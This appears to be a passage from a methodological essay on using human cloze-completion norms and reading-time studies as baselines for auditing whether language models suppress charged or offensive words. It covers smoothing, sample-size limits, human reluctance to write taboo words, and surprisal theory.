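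The distance from people therefore varies a lot between models, and training unrelated to charged words can change it. Mistral began further from people than GPT-2 but ended closer. An auditor can't assume that Pythia's figure of 0.25 applies to an assistant.

### Adjusting for ordinary words

Comparing a model directly with cloze norms would show apparent suppression even in Pythia, of about 1.6 bits for ordinary words that three in four people supply. An auditor can still use cloze norms to find ordinary words that people expect as much as the charged word, and then use the probabilities the model usually gives those words as the baseline.

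The auditor first collects cloze answers for two sets of sentences, one in which people often supply charged words and one in which they supply ordinary words. Next comes the whole-word probability of each answer in the audited model. The auditor then fits a curve to the ordinary words alone, which gives the model's usual probability for a word at each level of cloze. Finally, the auditor compares each charged word with the curve:

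adjusted shortfall = log2(usual probability of ordinary words with the same cloze ÷ probability of the charged word)

Suppose 75 per cent of people complete a sentence with a certain charged word. Suppose also that the audited model, like Pythia, gives a probability of about 0.25 to ordinary words that people supply equally often. If the model gives the charged word 0.05, the raw shortfall is log2(0.75 ÷ 0.05), or 3.9 bits. The general gap between people and the model accounts for 1.6 bits of this. The adjusted shortfall is the remaining log2(0.25 ÷ 0.05), or 2.3 bits, and only this part needs an explanation specific to the charged word.

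The gap depends on the cloze probability, so subtracting 1.6 bits from every word would be simpler than fitting a curve but would give wrong answers. In Pythia, the gap almost disappeared for words that one person in a hundred supplied. If a similar model gave a charged word with a cloze probability of 0.01 only a third of that probability, the raw shortfall would be 1.6 bits. The flat correction would reduce that shortfall to zero, while the curve would leave it nearly unchanged.

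The curve also has to come from the audited model itself, because post-training often makes an assistant concentrate probability on a single answer. For example, an assistant might give a probability of 0.95 to a word that 75 per cent of people supply and 0.01 to a word that 10 per cent supply in the same sentence. The first word would have a negative shortfall and the second a shortfall of 3.3 bits, though both may be harmless. If charged words tend to be people's second choice, they will look suppressed in such a model just because they are second choices. The ordinary words should therefore also include second choices, from sentences where people disagree to a similar degree.

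Even a well-fitted curve describes only the average, and Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found that individual words varied greatly around it. If the average is 0.25, half of the ordinary words could have a probability of 0.45 and the other half 0.05, so a charged word at 0.05 would be as likely as half of the ordinary words. It would also be better to fit the curve to surprisal than to raw probability, because a few likely words can pull up an average of probabilities. In this example, the average surprisal corresponds to a probability of 0.15, so the adjusted shortfall would be 1.6 bits instead of 2.3.

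The ordinary words in the example lie 1.6 bits above or below their average surprisal, so a single charged word 1.6 bits worse than average could easily be due to chance. The average of 25 such words from unrelated sentences would typically vary by only about 0.3 bits, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation if 25 charged words were 1.6 bits worse on average. The adjustment can therefore provide evidence that a group of charged words is suppressed, even when it can't show whether any one of them is. It still assumes that people answer candidly, but they may also hold back a charged word when a researcher asks them to fill in the blank.

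## How much a hundred answers per sentence can show

The adjustment for ordinary words treats each cloze probability as known, but it is estimated from a small group of people. If 5 of 100 people complete a sentence with a certain word, another 100 might give it twice or nine times. The usual estimate of this error treats every answer as a draw from one fixed set of probabilities. As Jacobs and colleagues point out, this assumes that everyone has the same chance of giving each word. The assumption doesn't affect the error estimate for a single sentence, because the count in a random sample of 100 people varies by the same amount whether everybody has a 5 per cent chance of writing the word or 5 per cent of people always write it and the rest never do.

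### What a count can rule out

Suppose that nobody writes a certain word. If its probability is p, one person leaves it out with probability 1 − p, and n people all leave it out with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which such a result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

With 100 answers the upper limit is 3.0 per cent, and with 40, as in the Provo passages, it is 7.2 per cent. If none of 100 people wrote a charged word and a model gives it a probability of 0.0001, the shortfall could be as large as 8.2 bits. It could also be zero, because a count of zero sets no lower limit on the baseline.

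Once somebody has written the word, there is a lower limit as well. The ranges below are 95 per cent limits for 100 answers:

| People who wrote the word | Probabilities compatible with the count | Width of the range in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0% | unlimited |
| 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% | 7.7 |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 2.8 |
| 20 | 12.7% to 29.2% | 1.2 |
| 50 | 39.8% to 60.2% | 0.6 |

A hundred answers are therefore enough to estimate how often people supply a word if half of them do, but almost useless if only one does. If five people wrote a charged word and the model gives it a probability of 0.4 per cent, the shortfall is 3.6 bits, with limits of 2.0 and 4.8. If the model gives it 2 per cent, the shortfall is 1.3 bits, but the limits are −0.3 and 2.5, so there may be no shortfall.

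An auditor can also start from the model's probability and calculate how likely the human count would be if that probability were correct. If the model gives a word 1 per cent, five or more of 100 people would write it by chance about 3 times in 1,000. A count that high is good evidence about a word chosen in advance, but in an audit the size of the April one, with 4,442 contexts, about 15 such words would reach it by chance.

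Choosing words after seeing the counts causes a related error. An auditor might keep only the charged words that at least five people wrote, to be sure people use them. But a word with a true probability of 3 per cent gets five or more of the hundred answers about 18 per cent of the time, and whenever it does, its baseline is at least 0.7 bits too high. The auditor can avoid this by using half the respondents to choose the words and the other half to estimate their probabilities.

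### Words that nobody wrote

A count of zero also causes a practical problem, because zero has no logarithm and the word therefore has no surprisal. Researchers usually deal with this by smoothing, which takes some probability from the words people wrote and gives it to the words they did not. Nair and Oh used a form of add-one smoothing:

smoothed probability = (number of people who wrote the word + 1) ÷ (number of answers + V)

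The formula adds one imaginary answer for each of V different words. A larger V gives unseen words more probability in total but less each. With 90 answers and V set to 200, an unseen word gets a probability of 1/290, which is a surprisal of 8.2 bits.

Smoothing gives every unseen word the same value, however unlikely the word is. If the true probability of "appoggiatura" in a sentence about lunch is 1 in 100,000, or 16.6 bits, a perfectly accurate model would give it that probability, but comparing the model with the smoothed baseline would show a shortfall of 8.4 bits. Many slurs are rare enough for this to happen, so an audit that used smoothed norms could report strong suppression in a model that had none.

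For answers that most people give, smoothing hides suppression. If 82 of 90 people write "glasses", its cloze probability is 0.91, but the smoothed value is 83/290, or 0.29. A model that gave "glasses" a probability of only 0.29 would appear to match people, even though it was 1.7 bits below the cloze probability. These distortions matter less for Nair and Oh, who used the values to predict reading times with a regression that rescales them anyway.

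The reading times also did not determine the right value of V. Nair and Oh tried six values from 50 to 2,000 and chose 200 because it fitted best, but the fit hardly changed across the range. With 90 answers, the surprisal of an unseen word is 7.1 bits when V is 50 and 11.0 bits when V is 2,000, so an arbitrary choice of V can change a shortfall by almost 4 bits. The choice of formula can change it too. de Varda, Marelli and Amenta (2023), in *Cloze probability, predictability ratings, and computational estimates for 205 English sentences*, replaced V with the number of different words people gave for the sentence. If 80 people gave ten different words, an unseen word gets a probability of 1/90 (6.5 bits) under that formula and 1/280 (8.1 bits) under Nair and Oh's.

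The answers contain some information about unseen words as a group. The Good–Turing estimate of their total probability is roughly the share of answers that only one person gave. *Filling the gap* (Frade, Santi and Raposo, 2023) reports this share for 268 Portuguese sentences with about 30 answers each. It averaged 11 per cent overall, 4 per cent where more than four in five people agreed on a word, and 26 per cent where no word had more than a fifth of the answers. By comparison, if 90 people give ten different words, smoothing with V set to 200 reserves 66 per cent for words that nobody wrote. An auditor could use the Good–Turing figure to set a more sensible total, but would still have to guess how to divide it among thousands of unseen words.

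### GPT-2 with its probabilities made coarser

Nair and Oh had found that surprisal from GPT-2 predicted reading times better than surprisal from cloze answers, at least in eye-tracking data. To find out why, they gave GPT-2 three weaknesses of the cloze task, one at a time. After each change, they measured how much its surprisal improved predictions of six measures of reading time that already accounted for a word's length, position and frequency.

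For their first change, Nair and Oh drew as many words from GPT-2 for each context as there had been human answers, between about 40 and 90, then counted and smoothed them like cloze data. They repeated the draw five times and reported the median result. The predictions became worse, and GPT-2 no longer did better than people. Much of its advantage therefore came from having exact probabilities instead of a few dozen samples.

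This suggests that people's expectations may be finer than published norms can measure, and that norms with more answers would make a better baseline. It also shows how much detail the existing norms lose. With 40 answers and the same smoothing, every word GPT-2 failed to produce gets a probability of 1/240, so a word with a true probability of 1 in 300 looks the same as one with a probability of 1 in a million.

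The second change removed distinctions between similar words. Nair and Oh clustered GPT-2's tokens by the vectors the model uses to represent them, and gave each token the total probability of its cluster, so "couch" and "sofa" would get the same probability if they were in the same cluster. This also made the predictions worse. An auditor with few answers could get larger counts by merging synonyms, but merging "housewife" with "homemaker" would hide a model's preference for the milder word, which is the kind of change the audit is meant to detect.

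The experiment is weaker evidence that readers distinguish close synonyms. The main results came from grouping about 50,000 tokens into 80 clusters, an average of more than 600 each, and one cluster contained "mother", "boy", "orphan" and "grandfathers". Nair and Oh got the same pattern with 1,000 clusters, but even those averaged about 50 tokens each.

For the third change, they kept GPT-2's probabilities only for tokens that occur at least 10,000 times per billion words and gave every rarer token the same small value, however well it fit the sentence. This imitates respondents who never think of rare words, and it too made the predictions worse. The effect was probably smaller for one set of texts, whose sentences contain only common words. This implies that reading times carry information about rare words that cloze answers lack. In an audit, cloze norms are therefore a poor baseline for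 rare slurs, even where they work well for "hive" or "glasses".

The losses were largest for eye movements on the Provo passages, where the human answers helped explain reading times even after Nair and Oh accounted for the altered GPT-2.

They also tried to fill the gaps in the cloze data by estimating the probability of a word nobody had written from similar words that people had written, so that answers of "couch" would raise the estimate for "sofa". This predicted reading times poorly. The method would be especially risky for charged words, because a slur's baseline would come from the polite word for the same group.

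### Pooling many sentences

A hundred answers give only a rough estimate of a rare word's probability in one sentence, but pooling many sentences gives a much more precise estimate of the average. Suppose an auditor has 200 sentences with 100 answers each, and people supply the charged word 1 per cent of the time. In a single sentence, one charged answer out of 100 leaves a range of 7.7 bits for the word's probability. All 200 sentences together would yield about 200 charged answers out of 20,000, which would put the average probability between 0.87 and 1.15 per cent, a range of only 0.4 bits.

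Pooling also makes smoothing unnecessary, because sentences with no charged answers simply add zero to the total. The auditor adds up the model's probabilities, each multiplied by the number of people who completed that sentence, to get the number of charged answers the model would predict:

pooled shortfall = log2(charged answers people gave ÷ charged answers the model predicts)

If people gave 200 charged answers and the model predicts 50, the pooled shortfall is 2 bits. If people also gave 200 control answers and the model predicts 140, the shortfall for control words is about 0.5 bits, and the remaining 1.5 bits are specific to the charged words.

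The total is evidence about the category as a whole, because very different patterns can produce it. The model would predict 50 answers if it gave every word a quarter of its human probability, or if it gave a quarter of the words their full human probability and almost eliminated the rest. Common answers can also dominate the total. If half of the respondents complete one sentence with a charged word, that sentence alone supplies 50 of the 200 answers. Pooling sentences in groups with similar cloze probabilities would help, but the limits for each group would be wider.

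The usefulness of an average over sentences also depends on which sentences it includes. If a slur appeared nowhere among the 326,673 answers in the norms of Peelle and colleagues, its average probability would be below about 1 in 109,000. But most of those sentences would give nobody a reason to write it, so this limit would be little help in estimating its probability in a sentence where it fitted.

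The limits of 0.87 and 1.15 per cent also assume that all 20,000 answers are independent, so here it matters whether everyone has the same chance of writing a charged word. Each of the 303 people in those norms completed about a third of the sentences. If only a tenth of the population ever writes charged words, a sample of 303 should include about 30 such people, but 20 or 40 would not be unusual. The pooled rate would be twice as high, or one bit higher, with 40 as with 20, and adding sentences would not reduce that difference. The auditor should therefore calculate the limits by resampling people instead of answers. This requires norms that link each answer to the person who gave it, as the *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* does.

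### Asking more people

The Munich database, published in April 2026, shows how little a larger sample helps with rare words. Its researchers kept 231 of the 232 people they recruited, but not everyone completed every sentence. The 619 German sentences have between 48 and 205 answers each, with an average of 138. For a word that nobody wrote, the upper limit on its probability is 6.1 per cent at 48 answers and 1.5 per cent at 205.

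All 201 people who completed "At night, the streetlamp gives off bright" wrote "light", so the probability of any other word is likely below 1.5 per cent. "The little spider hid under the" drew much more varied answers. Of 200 people, 46 wrote "bed", 23 wrote "table", 20 wrote "couch" and one wrote "fence". The probability of "fence" could be from 0.01 to 2.8 per cent.

Each doubling of the number of respondents lowers the limit for an unseen word by one bit. Lowering it from 3 per cent to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 people per sentence. Even a word with a probability of 1 per cent needs about 3,200 answers before its estimate is likely to be within half a bit of the true value. At the rate Peelle and colleagues paid, those answers would cost about $48 a sentence, or more than $200,000 for all the contexts of the April audit.

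Pivel-Villanueva, Sterner and Knolle (2026), in *Can LLMs capture stable human-generated sentence entropy measures?*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about entropy, the average surprisal of the answers to a sentence. Using the English norms and 476 of the Munich sentences, they shuffled each sentence's answers 1,000 times and recalculated the entropy as each answer was added. They counted it as stable once the average changed by less than 0.005 bits per answer for several steps in a row. Ninety per cent of sentences were stable after 81 answers in English and 111 in German. Sentences on which people mostly agreed needed only about 20 answers.

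These results support collecting about 100 answers to measure how predictable a sentence is, but they don't show that 100 is enough to estimate the probability of one uncommon word. In an example from the same paper, 82 of 100 people say that a woman takes her tea with milk and "sugar", 12 say "honey" and 6 say "stevia". If one more person says "lemon", the entropy rises by only 0.07 bits, while the estimated probability of "lemon" rises from zero to 1 per cent.

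### Asking a different question

A researcher can ask each person for more words instead of recruiting more people. Frade and colleagues asked a second group for up to three completions per sentence and got an average of 2.4. For "Every day the grandmother waters her", 74 per cent of the first answers were "plants" and 17 per cent were "flowers". Across all their answers, 20 of the 23 people gave "plants" and 20 gave "flowers".

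Extra answers can show that people readily think of a charged word even when it is not their first choice, but they do not measure how likely people are to write it next. "Flowers" is less likely than "plants" to be the next word, and a model that gives it 17 per cent is not wrong. To use such data as a baseline, an auditor would also have to sample up to three different words from the model, then compare how often the charged word appears in the model's answers and in people's.

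Time limits address another weakness, which is that people can think about a cloze answer for as long as they like. A reader's eyes typically rest on a word for only 200 to 250 milliseconds, according to the review *Prediction in reading*. UT Linguistics' *New publication by Meg Grant and collaborators* (2015) reproduces the abstract of an experiment in which Adrian Staub, Grant and colleagues asked people to say their completions aloud and timed them. More probable answers came faster, and an answer of a given probability came faster when the sentence strongly favoured one word.

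Staub and colleagues explained this as a race in which several candidate words become active at once and the person says the first to reach a threshold. If so, a word that regularly finishes a close second may have a cloze probability near zero even though people nearly said it. Response times could show how close the race was between words that people said, but there are no response times for a word that nobody said.

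In the Munich database, one group heard the sentences and had 3.5 seconds to speak, while another read them and typed without a time limit. The spoken answers were slightly more varied, with entropy 0.31 bits higher. The time limit may not be the reason, since the groups also differed in age and in whether they heard or read the sentences. Even 3.5 seconds is at least 14 times as long as a typical fixation.

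The most useful alternative for rare words is to show people the word and ask how much they expected it. De Varda and colleagues did this for 1,726 words in 205 sentences. About 80 people completed each sentence opening. About 60 others saw the same opening with the actual next word and rated from 1 to 5 how much they expected that word, not how sensible it was. Every word gets a rating this way, including those with probabilities below 1 in 1,000, which de Varda and colleagues say will be virtually absent from cloze answers. Ratings also predicted several measures of reading and brain activity better than cloze did. They also cost less, at £3.13 per person instead of £5.63 for a similar number of items.

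A rating can't go directly into the formula for the shortfall because it isn't a probability. But an auditor could use ratings in place of cloze in the adjustment for ordinary words, comparing each charged word with ordinary words that have the same average rating. This would stop working at the bottom of the scale, where words with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 might both be rated 1.

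Asking people to compare two words gives an answer closer to a probability. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), 54 people saw a text and two candidate tokens, one of which came next, and estimated the probability that it was the first one. Someone who gives a charged word a 10 per cent chance and a neutral word 90 per cent judges the neutral word nine times as likely, a difference of 3.2 bits. If the neutral word has a cloze probability of 0.40, the charged word's baseline is about 0.04, even if nobody wrote it. The method depends on people judging odds accurately, which becomes harder as the odds become more extreme.

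Both methods show the charged word to respondents, who may then rate a slur as unexpected because it is unpleasant. That error would lower the baseline and make a suppressed word look normal, and a larger sample would not reduce it.

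## Whether people hold back the same words

A person completing a sentence can think of a slur and type something milder. If many people do this, the slur's cloze probability understates how often people think of it, and a model that avoids the word to the same degree seems to match them. Suppose 20 per cent of people would write a slur if they gave the first word that came to mind, but only 5 per cent actually write it. A model that gives the slur a probability of 5 per cent has a measured shortfall of zero, but its shortfall against candid answers would be 2 bits. Nobody can observe candid answers directly, so the evidence comes from ordinary text, slips of the tongue and experiments in which people swear on request.

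### Cloze answers and ordinary text

Smith and Levy compared people's answers with the words that usually follow the same opening in written text. They took 300 four-word sentence openings from a table of word sequences in a trillion words of web text. Each opening had to occur at least 250 times, so that they could count how often each word came next instead of estimating it with a model. They also removed spam, stock phrases and openings with a special use on the web, such as "If you leave the", which usually comes before "field blank" there. Then 134 students at the University of California, San Diego, typed continuations for the openings.

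The correlation between the two sets of probabilities, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.52. It was 0.59 when Smith and Levy used American books published since 1960 instead of the web. Some of the differences were large:

| Opening | Next word | Web text | People | Shortfall of the web text, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When she began to | cry | 2.5% | 19% | 2.9 |
| In the winter and | fall | 2.3% | 19% | 3.0 |
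| After a cup of | tea | 39.1% | 61% | 0.6 |
| He played a key | role | 94% | 42% | −1.2 |

A model that had learned the web frequencies perfectly would therefore have a shortfall of 2.9 bits on "cry", with no suppression at all.

To find out which words people favour, Smith and Levy fitted a formula that starts from a word's probability in text and adjusts it for the word's other properties:

p(answer) is proportional to p(word in text)^a × e^(b × property of the word)

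The formula has one such b for each property. If a is 1 and every b is zero, people's answers match the text exactly. The fitted value of a was 0.79, so when one word is ten times as likely as another in text, people give it only about six times as often. The b terms showed that people over-produced familiar and concrete words, words that occur in many kinds of context, and words associated with the opening. For example, "winter" brings "fall" to mind, even though people normally say "fall and winter".

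Students may also have avoided words that children learn early. Smith and Levy suggest that the formal setting of an experiment led the students to use more formal language. If so, swear words should be affected more than most, but the study did not test them.

Smith and Levy then asked whether these biases come only from the cloze task or also affect what readers expect. They chose 179 of the openings, wrote two sentences for each with different continuations, and had 38 students read them one word at a time. Cloze probability predicted reading times after they controlled for frequency in text, but frequency in text added nothing once they controlled for cloze probability. When they also controlled for familiarity and the other word properties, cloze probability still helped predict reading times in the analysis based on web text, but not reliably in the one based on books, which had less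 data.

At least some of the biases therefore seem to reflect what people really expect, which supports using human baselines. But Smith and Levy could not tell which ones. People might favour formal words when typing for a researcher without expecting them any more when reading. If so, cloze norms would understate how much people expect a swear word.

### Taboo slips of the tongue

Experiments on speech errors give better evidence that people stop themselves from using offensive words. In the early 1980s Motley, Camden and Baars used a task that provokes spoonerisms, in which the first sounds of two words change places. People silently read several word pairs with the same pattern of first sounds, then said aloud a pair with the pattern reversed. "Tool kits" could then come out as "cool tits". According to the review *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, people made fewer taboo slips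 like this than harmless ones, such as "cool tarts" for "tool carts". Their skin response, a sign of emotional arousal, was also higher on the taboo trials even when they made no slip. The usual interpretation is that they had mentally formed the taboo phrase and caught it before speaking.

Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, repeated the task with 32 German students. Each student said 152 word pairs that could produce a taboo slip and 152 that could produce a neutral one, with the two sets matched for length and word frequency. Taboo slips occurred on 0.43 per cent of trials and neutral slips on 0.91 per cent, a difference of 1.1 bits, but these rates represent only about 21 taboo slips and 44 neutral ones. Brain recordings showed a somewhat stronger response to the taboo pairs at one electrode, but the difference across all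 the electrodes analysed was not statistically significant.

Results from this task do not all agree. *Slips of the tongue in patients with Gilles de la Tourette syndrome* also reports fewer taboo slips than neutral ones, and slower speech on the taboo trials. But in *When the brain tames the tongue* (2011), Severens and colleagues got slips on about 1 per cent of trials, and Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues report that more of those slips were taboo than neutral. With so few slips, a few more or fewer of either kind can reverse the result.

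Dhooge and Hartsuiker used a task that causes many more errors, described for a general audience in the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Your Language! Of Course–But How Do We Actually Do That?* Twenty Dutch speakers named pictures as fast as they could while ignoring a word printed on top. They said the printed word by mistake on 21 per cent of trials when it was neutral and 9 per cent when it was taboo, a difference of 1.2 bits. In a second experiment, which asked for accuracy, nobody said the printed word, but people took 841 milliseconds to name a picture with a taboo word on it and 803 with a neutral one. The delay suggests that they prepared to say the taboo word and then stopped, since they should have been faster if they had just ignored it more successfully.

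These experiments show that people can reject an offensive word after thinking of it, but the effect may be larger or smaller in a cloze task. The taboo word is always a mistake in the laboratory tasks, whereas it may be the best answer in a sentence that calls for a slur, so people have less reason to reject it. But someone typing an answer has much longer to reconsider than someone speaking under time pressure.

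### Swearing on request

Privacy might make people more candid. The closest thing to a test comes from Jay and Jay (2015), in *Taboo word fluency and knowledge of slurs and general pejoratives*, who asked American students to list as many swear words as they could. In their first study, 43 students each spoke into a recorder for a minute while the experimenter was out of the room. In their second, 49 students wrote their lists in booklets for two minutes. Jay and Jay expected that people who were reluctant to swear aloud would produce more taboo words in writing. Both groups also listed animals and words beginning with particular letters:

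| Average number of words | Spoken, one minute | Written, two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 9.3 | 10.9 |
| Animals | 21.6 | 25.6 |
| Words beginning with a given letter | 13.5 | 19.8 |

People listed 43 per cent as many swear words as animals in both the spoken and the written study. They listed 69 per cent as many swear words as words for a given letter when speaking, and 55 per cent when writing, so writing did not seem to reduce any reluctance. However, writing may not have been more private, because the writers worked in groups and the speakers were alone. The speakers took 0.4 seconds longer to start listing swear words than animals, which could be because they were reluctant or because swear words were harder to think of.

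The speakers' lists also contained far fewer slurs than general swear words. The two most common swear words appeared 42 and 37 times, while the most common racial slur appeared five times. This difference could come from the instructions rather than from people holding back slurs in particular, because the instructions asked for "curse words or swear words" and many people would not count a racial slur as either. Asking for offensive words also gives people permission to use them, which an ordinary cloze task doesn't.

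None of these experiments gave people sentences that call for a charged word and varied who would see their answers. An auditor would need such an experiment to estimate how much people hold back, and it would be fairly cheap to run. If privacy raised the share of people who wrote a slur from 5 to 10 per cent, two groups of about 430 people would usually be enough to detect the difference in a single sentence. At the rate Peelle and colleagues paid, those 860 people could complete 50 sentences each for about $650 before the website's fees. The auditor could also tell a third group that offensive answers were acceptable, to separate the effect of permission from that of privacy.

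### Offensive answers in published norms

Even when people do write an offensive word, it may not appear in the published norms. Peelle and colleagues counted curse words in their totals but listed them in a separate file, "censors.csv". If 5 of 100 people answered with the same curse word, the probabilities of the other answers would still be correct, but that word would be missing from the list. An auditor who assumed that nobody wrote the missing words would set that word's baseline at 0 instead of 0.05. The published probabilities for that sentence would add up to about 0.95, so a total well below 1 is a warning sign. Peelle and colleagues also released the raw answers and their code, so an auditor can recalculate the norms.

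Jacobs and Grobol warn that some of the human answers in these norms and many of the Pythia models' predictions contain profanity, sexually explicit words or other offensive material. This wording suggests that people hold back more than Pythia does, but Jacobs and Grobol give no counts. The difference may also arise because a model supplies far more words to look through. For one analysis, they used a model's 40 most probable continuations of each sentence, and very few sentences drew more than 40 different answers from people.

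An auditor could test this with existing data by calculating Pythia's pooled shortfall from the raw human answers. If Pythia predicted fewer control answers than people gave, as usual, but more charged ones, people's reluctance would be a likely explanation. Another would be that the Pile contains more offensive writing than these people would produce even in private.

Older norms lose charged words in other ways. In *Completion norms for 329 sentence contexts* (Bloom and Fischler, 1980), groups of about 100 University of Florida psychology students filled in booklets as part of a course requirement. The instructions said to "just be natural" but ruled out proper names, so the norms cannot cover politically sensitive ones such as "Leopold" or "Amritsar". Students were also told to avoid repeating themselves, which lowers the probability of any word that fits several sentences. The published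 lists include only answers with a probability above 0.01, so they don't distinguish a slur that one student in a hundred wrote from one that nobody wrote.

The *Munich Sentence (MuSe) Database* labels grammatical errors, invented words and proper nouns, and lets users decide which to exclude. Its published cleaning steps contain no rule about offensive words. It also allows a rough comparison of typed and spoken answers, because the two groups shared 246 sentence openings. If people are more careful when someone is recording them, the spoken answers should include fewer charged words, although the age difference between the groups would complicate the comparison.

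The larger problem is that a charged word wouldn't be a natural way to complete most of these sentences. The Munich researchers wrote theirs to be typical of everyday German, with openings such as "After gardening, she thoroughly washed her". The fact that nobody completes such a sentence with a slur doesn't show that people avoid slurs. An auditor could start by looking up the April audit's 1,177 charged words among the 13,438 different answers in the norms of Peelle and colleagues. The auditor would then need new sentences for any words that are absent or that appear only in sentences where they hardly fit.

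An auditor can make the opposite error by filling those sentences with hints. People over-produce words associated with the opening, so the hints could raise a charged word's cloze probability well above its frequency in text. An unsuppressed model would then have a shortfall on that word, as the web text did on "fall".

### Whether people hold back more as words get worse

If people hold back offensive words, they should do so more for the worst ones. Testing this requires a rating of how offensive each word is. A team led by Jamie Reilly at Temple University collected taboo ratings in 2020 for 1,194 words, including inoffensive ones for comparison. The auditor could choose words from across the range, write sentences that each word could plausibly end, collect cloze answers, and measure how often the words follow the same openings in text. The auditor can then add the taboo rating to the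 formula that Smith and Levy used, as another property of the word.

Suppose the rating's coefficient, b, is −0.35. Each extra point on the scale multiplies people's use of a word, relative to the other possible answers, by e^(−0.35), or about 0.7, a drop of about half a bit. If one word is rated four points higher than another, people's use of it relative to the other would be about 2 bits lower than the two words' frequencies in text predict. If b were close to zero, people would use offensive words about as often, relative to other words, as writers do.

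Some of the effect could come from unpleasantness instead of taboo, since people may avoid writing "funeral" or "tumour" without considering either word offensive. The Psychonomic Society's *Perfecting the profane* reports that a set of word properties explained 43 per cent of the variation in Reilly's ratings, and that the most important were how pleasant a word is and how strongly it arouses emotion. The auditor should add these two properties to the formula. More than half of the variation remains unexplained, so the ratings should still contain enough separate information to measure an effect of taboo itself.

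A clear effect would be a reason to distrust the human baseline, but correcting the baseline by adding the missing bits back would be risky, because the correction would come from text and writers may soften their language too. If writers and respondents hold a word back equally, b would be zero even though both avoid it. The ratings are also little use for political words. Few people would call "deportation" taboo, so a test based on swear words can't show whether respondents avoid it.

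### Who the respondents are

Even candid answers depend on who gives them. Whitley, Naylor and Hadley tested this in *Used to be a dime, now it's a dollar*, using sentences written in the 1970s for a hearing test. They recruited 60 younger and 60 older adults in Britain and the same numbers in the United States, and asked each person to supply the missing last word of half the sentences.

The original researchers had classed 200 of the sentences as predictable. Only 48 of these produced at least 67 per cent agreement within every group, with older and younger adults in each country counted as separate groups. For three of the 48, the most common word differed between groups.

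Age made a clear difference. In Britain, the most common answer to a predictable sentence came from 68 per cent of older adults on average and 60 per cent of younger ones, and the American figures were similar. The two countries agreed on average but often preferred different words, with different top answers for 37 of the 200 sentences. After "Ruth poured herself a cup of", British respondents consistently wrote "tea", while older Americans were almost evenly split between "tea" and "coffee". A model that matched the older Americans would have a shortfall of about one bit on "tea" against British norms. (Some of these differences are due to chance, since each of the four groups gave only about 30 answers per sentence.)

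The use of charged words probably varies more between countries than the use of words for drinks, because the same word can be offensive in one country and ordinary in another. "Fag" is a slur in the United States and an informal word for a cigarette in Britain. British people might often complete "He went outside for a quick" with "fag", while a model trained mainly on American text might give the word a lower probability, even without a filter.

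The people who complete cloze tasks are also an unusual sample for studying offensive language. The Provo respondents came from Brigham Young University, a Mormon university whose honour code asks students to avoid profanity, and Jay and Jay cite earlier research that found less swearing among religious people. Of the 231 people in the Munich database, 178 were women, and Jay and Jay note that women know about as many taboo words as men but use them less in public. Peelle and colleagues paid their respondents, some of whom may have worried that an offensive answer would lose them the payment.

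Norms also go out of date. Whitley and colleagues found that many of the hearing test's target words had become less common between 1990 and 2019, and one of its sentences describes a television with a 12-inch screen. Words can also become more or less offensive. If a term was ordinary in 1980 and is now a slur, a new model could show a large shortfall against Bloom and Fischler's norms only because people have stopped using the term. An auditor can avoid this by collecting new answers from the country and period that supplied most of the model's training text.

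## Reading times as evidence of what readers expect

Reading experiments avoid one weakness of the cloze task, because readers don't have to produce the charged word. The researcher puts it in the sentence and measures how long people take to read it. If they expected the word, they should read it quickly, whether or not they would have been willing to type it in a cloze task.

### Surprisal theory

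In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) note that more than 90 per cent of people continue "The children went outside to" with "play", but almost nobody continues "My brother came inside to" that way. The word makes sense in both sentences, yet people read it faster on average in the first. The review *Prediction in reading* credits Ehrlich and Rayner with first showing such effects in eye movements. They put the same word in two contexts in one experiment, and two different words in the same context in another.

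According to surprisal theory, which Hale proposed in 2001 and Levy developed in 2008, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. On this account, a reader has several interpretations of an unfinished sentence in mind and considers some more probable than others. Each new word changes those probabilities, and Levy showed that the size of the change equals the word's surprisal. A word with a probability of one in a thousand should therefore add about ten times as much reading time as a word with a probability of one-half.

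### From milliseconds to bits

Most reading-time data come from two methods. In self-paced reading, a person presses a button to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye tracking, a camera follows the reader's eyes. The eyes rest on one point and then jump about seven to nine letters ahead, according to *EMTeC*, a collection of eye movements on machine-written texts. First-pass duration is the time from when the eyes enter a word until they leave it in either direction. Go-past duration starts at the same moment but runs until the eyes move past the word to the right, so it includes any rereading of earlier words.

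A surprising word can also slow people down on the words after it. In Smith and Levy's eye-tracking data, the slowdown appeared on the surprising word and the next one. In their self-paced reading data, it began only on the next word and lasted for three words, so a researcher who timed only the surprising word would miss most of the effect. The total slowdown was nearly the same in both.

To convert times into bits, researchers fit a regression such as

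reading time = a + b × surprisal + c × length + d × log frequency + noise

People spend longer on long words and rare words in any context, so the regression has to control for length and frequency. The coefficient b is the number of milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. If b is 3, and people spend 9 ms longer on one word than on another of the same length and frequency, the slower word has about 3 bits more surprisal for them.

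The regression's frequency term can be inaccurate for charged words. If someone removed slurs from the text used to count frequencies, the regression will treat slurs as rarer than readers find them. It will then predict reading times that are too long, which could make a model look as though it suppressed those words.

### A straight line or a logarithm

Researchers agree that people read predictable words faster but disagree about the shape of the relationship. A straight line follows from a simple picture in which readers guess each word before they see it and lose a fixed amount of time when they are wrong. If they guess each word as often as it occurs, then

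average time = time when right + (1 − probability) × time lost when wrong

On this account, a word with a probability of 1 per cent takes almost as long to read as a word with a probability of one in a million, because readers almost never guess either.

A logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its reading time follows if people process the word in small parts. In Smith and Levy's example, the probability of "candy" is the probability of its first part multiplied by the probability of its second part given the first, while the time for the whole word is the sum of the times for the parts. A logarithm fits this pattern because it turns products into sums. Smith and Levy proved that, under mild assumptions, the total time approaches a logarithm of the word's probability as the number of parts grows, whatever rule relates each part's probability to its time.

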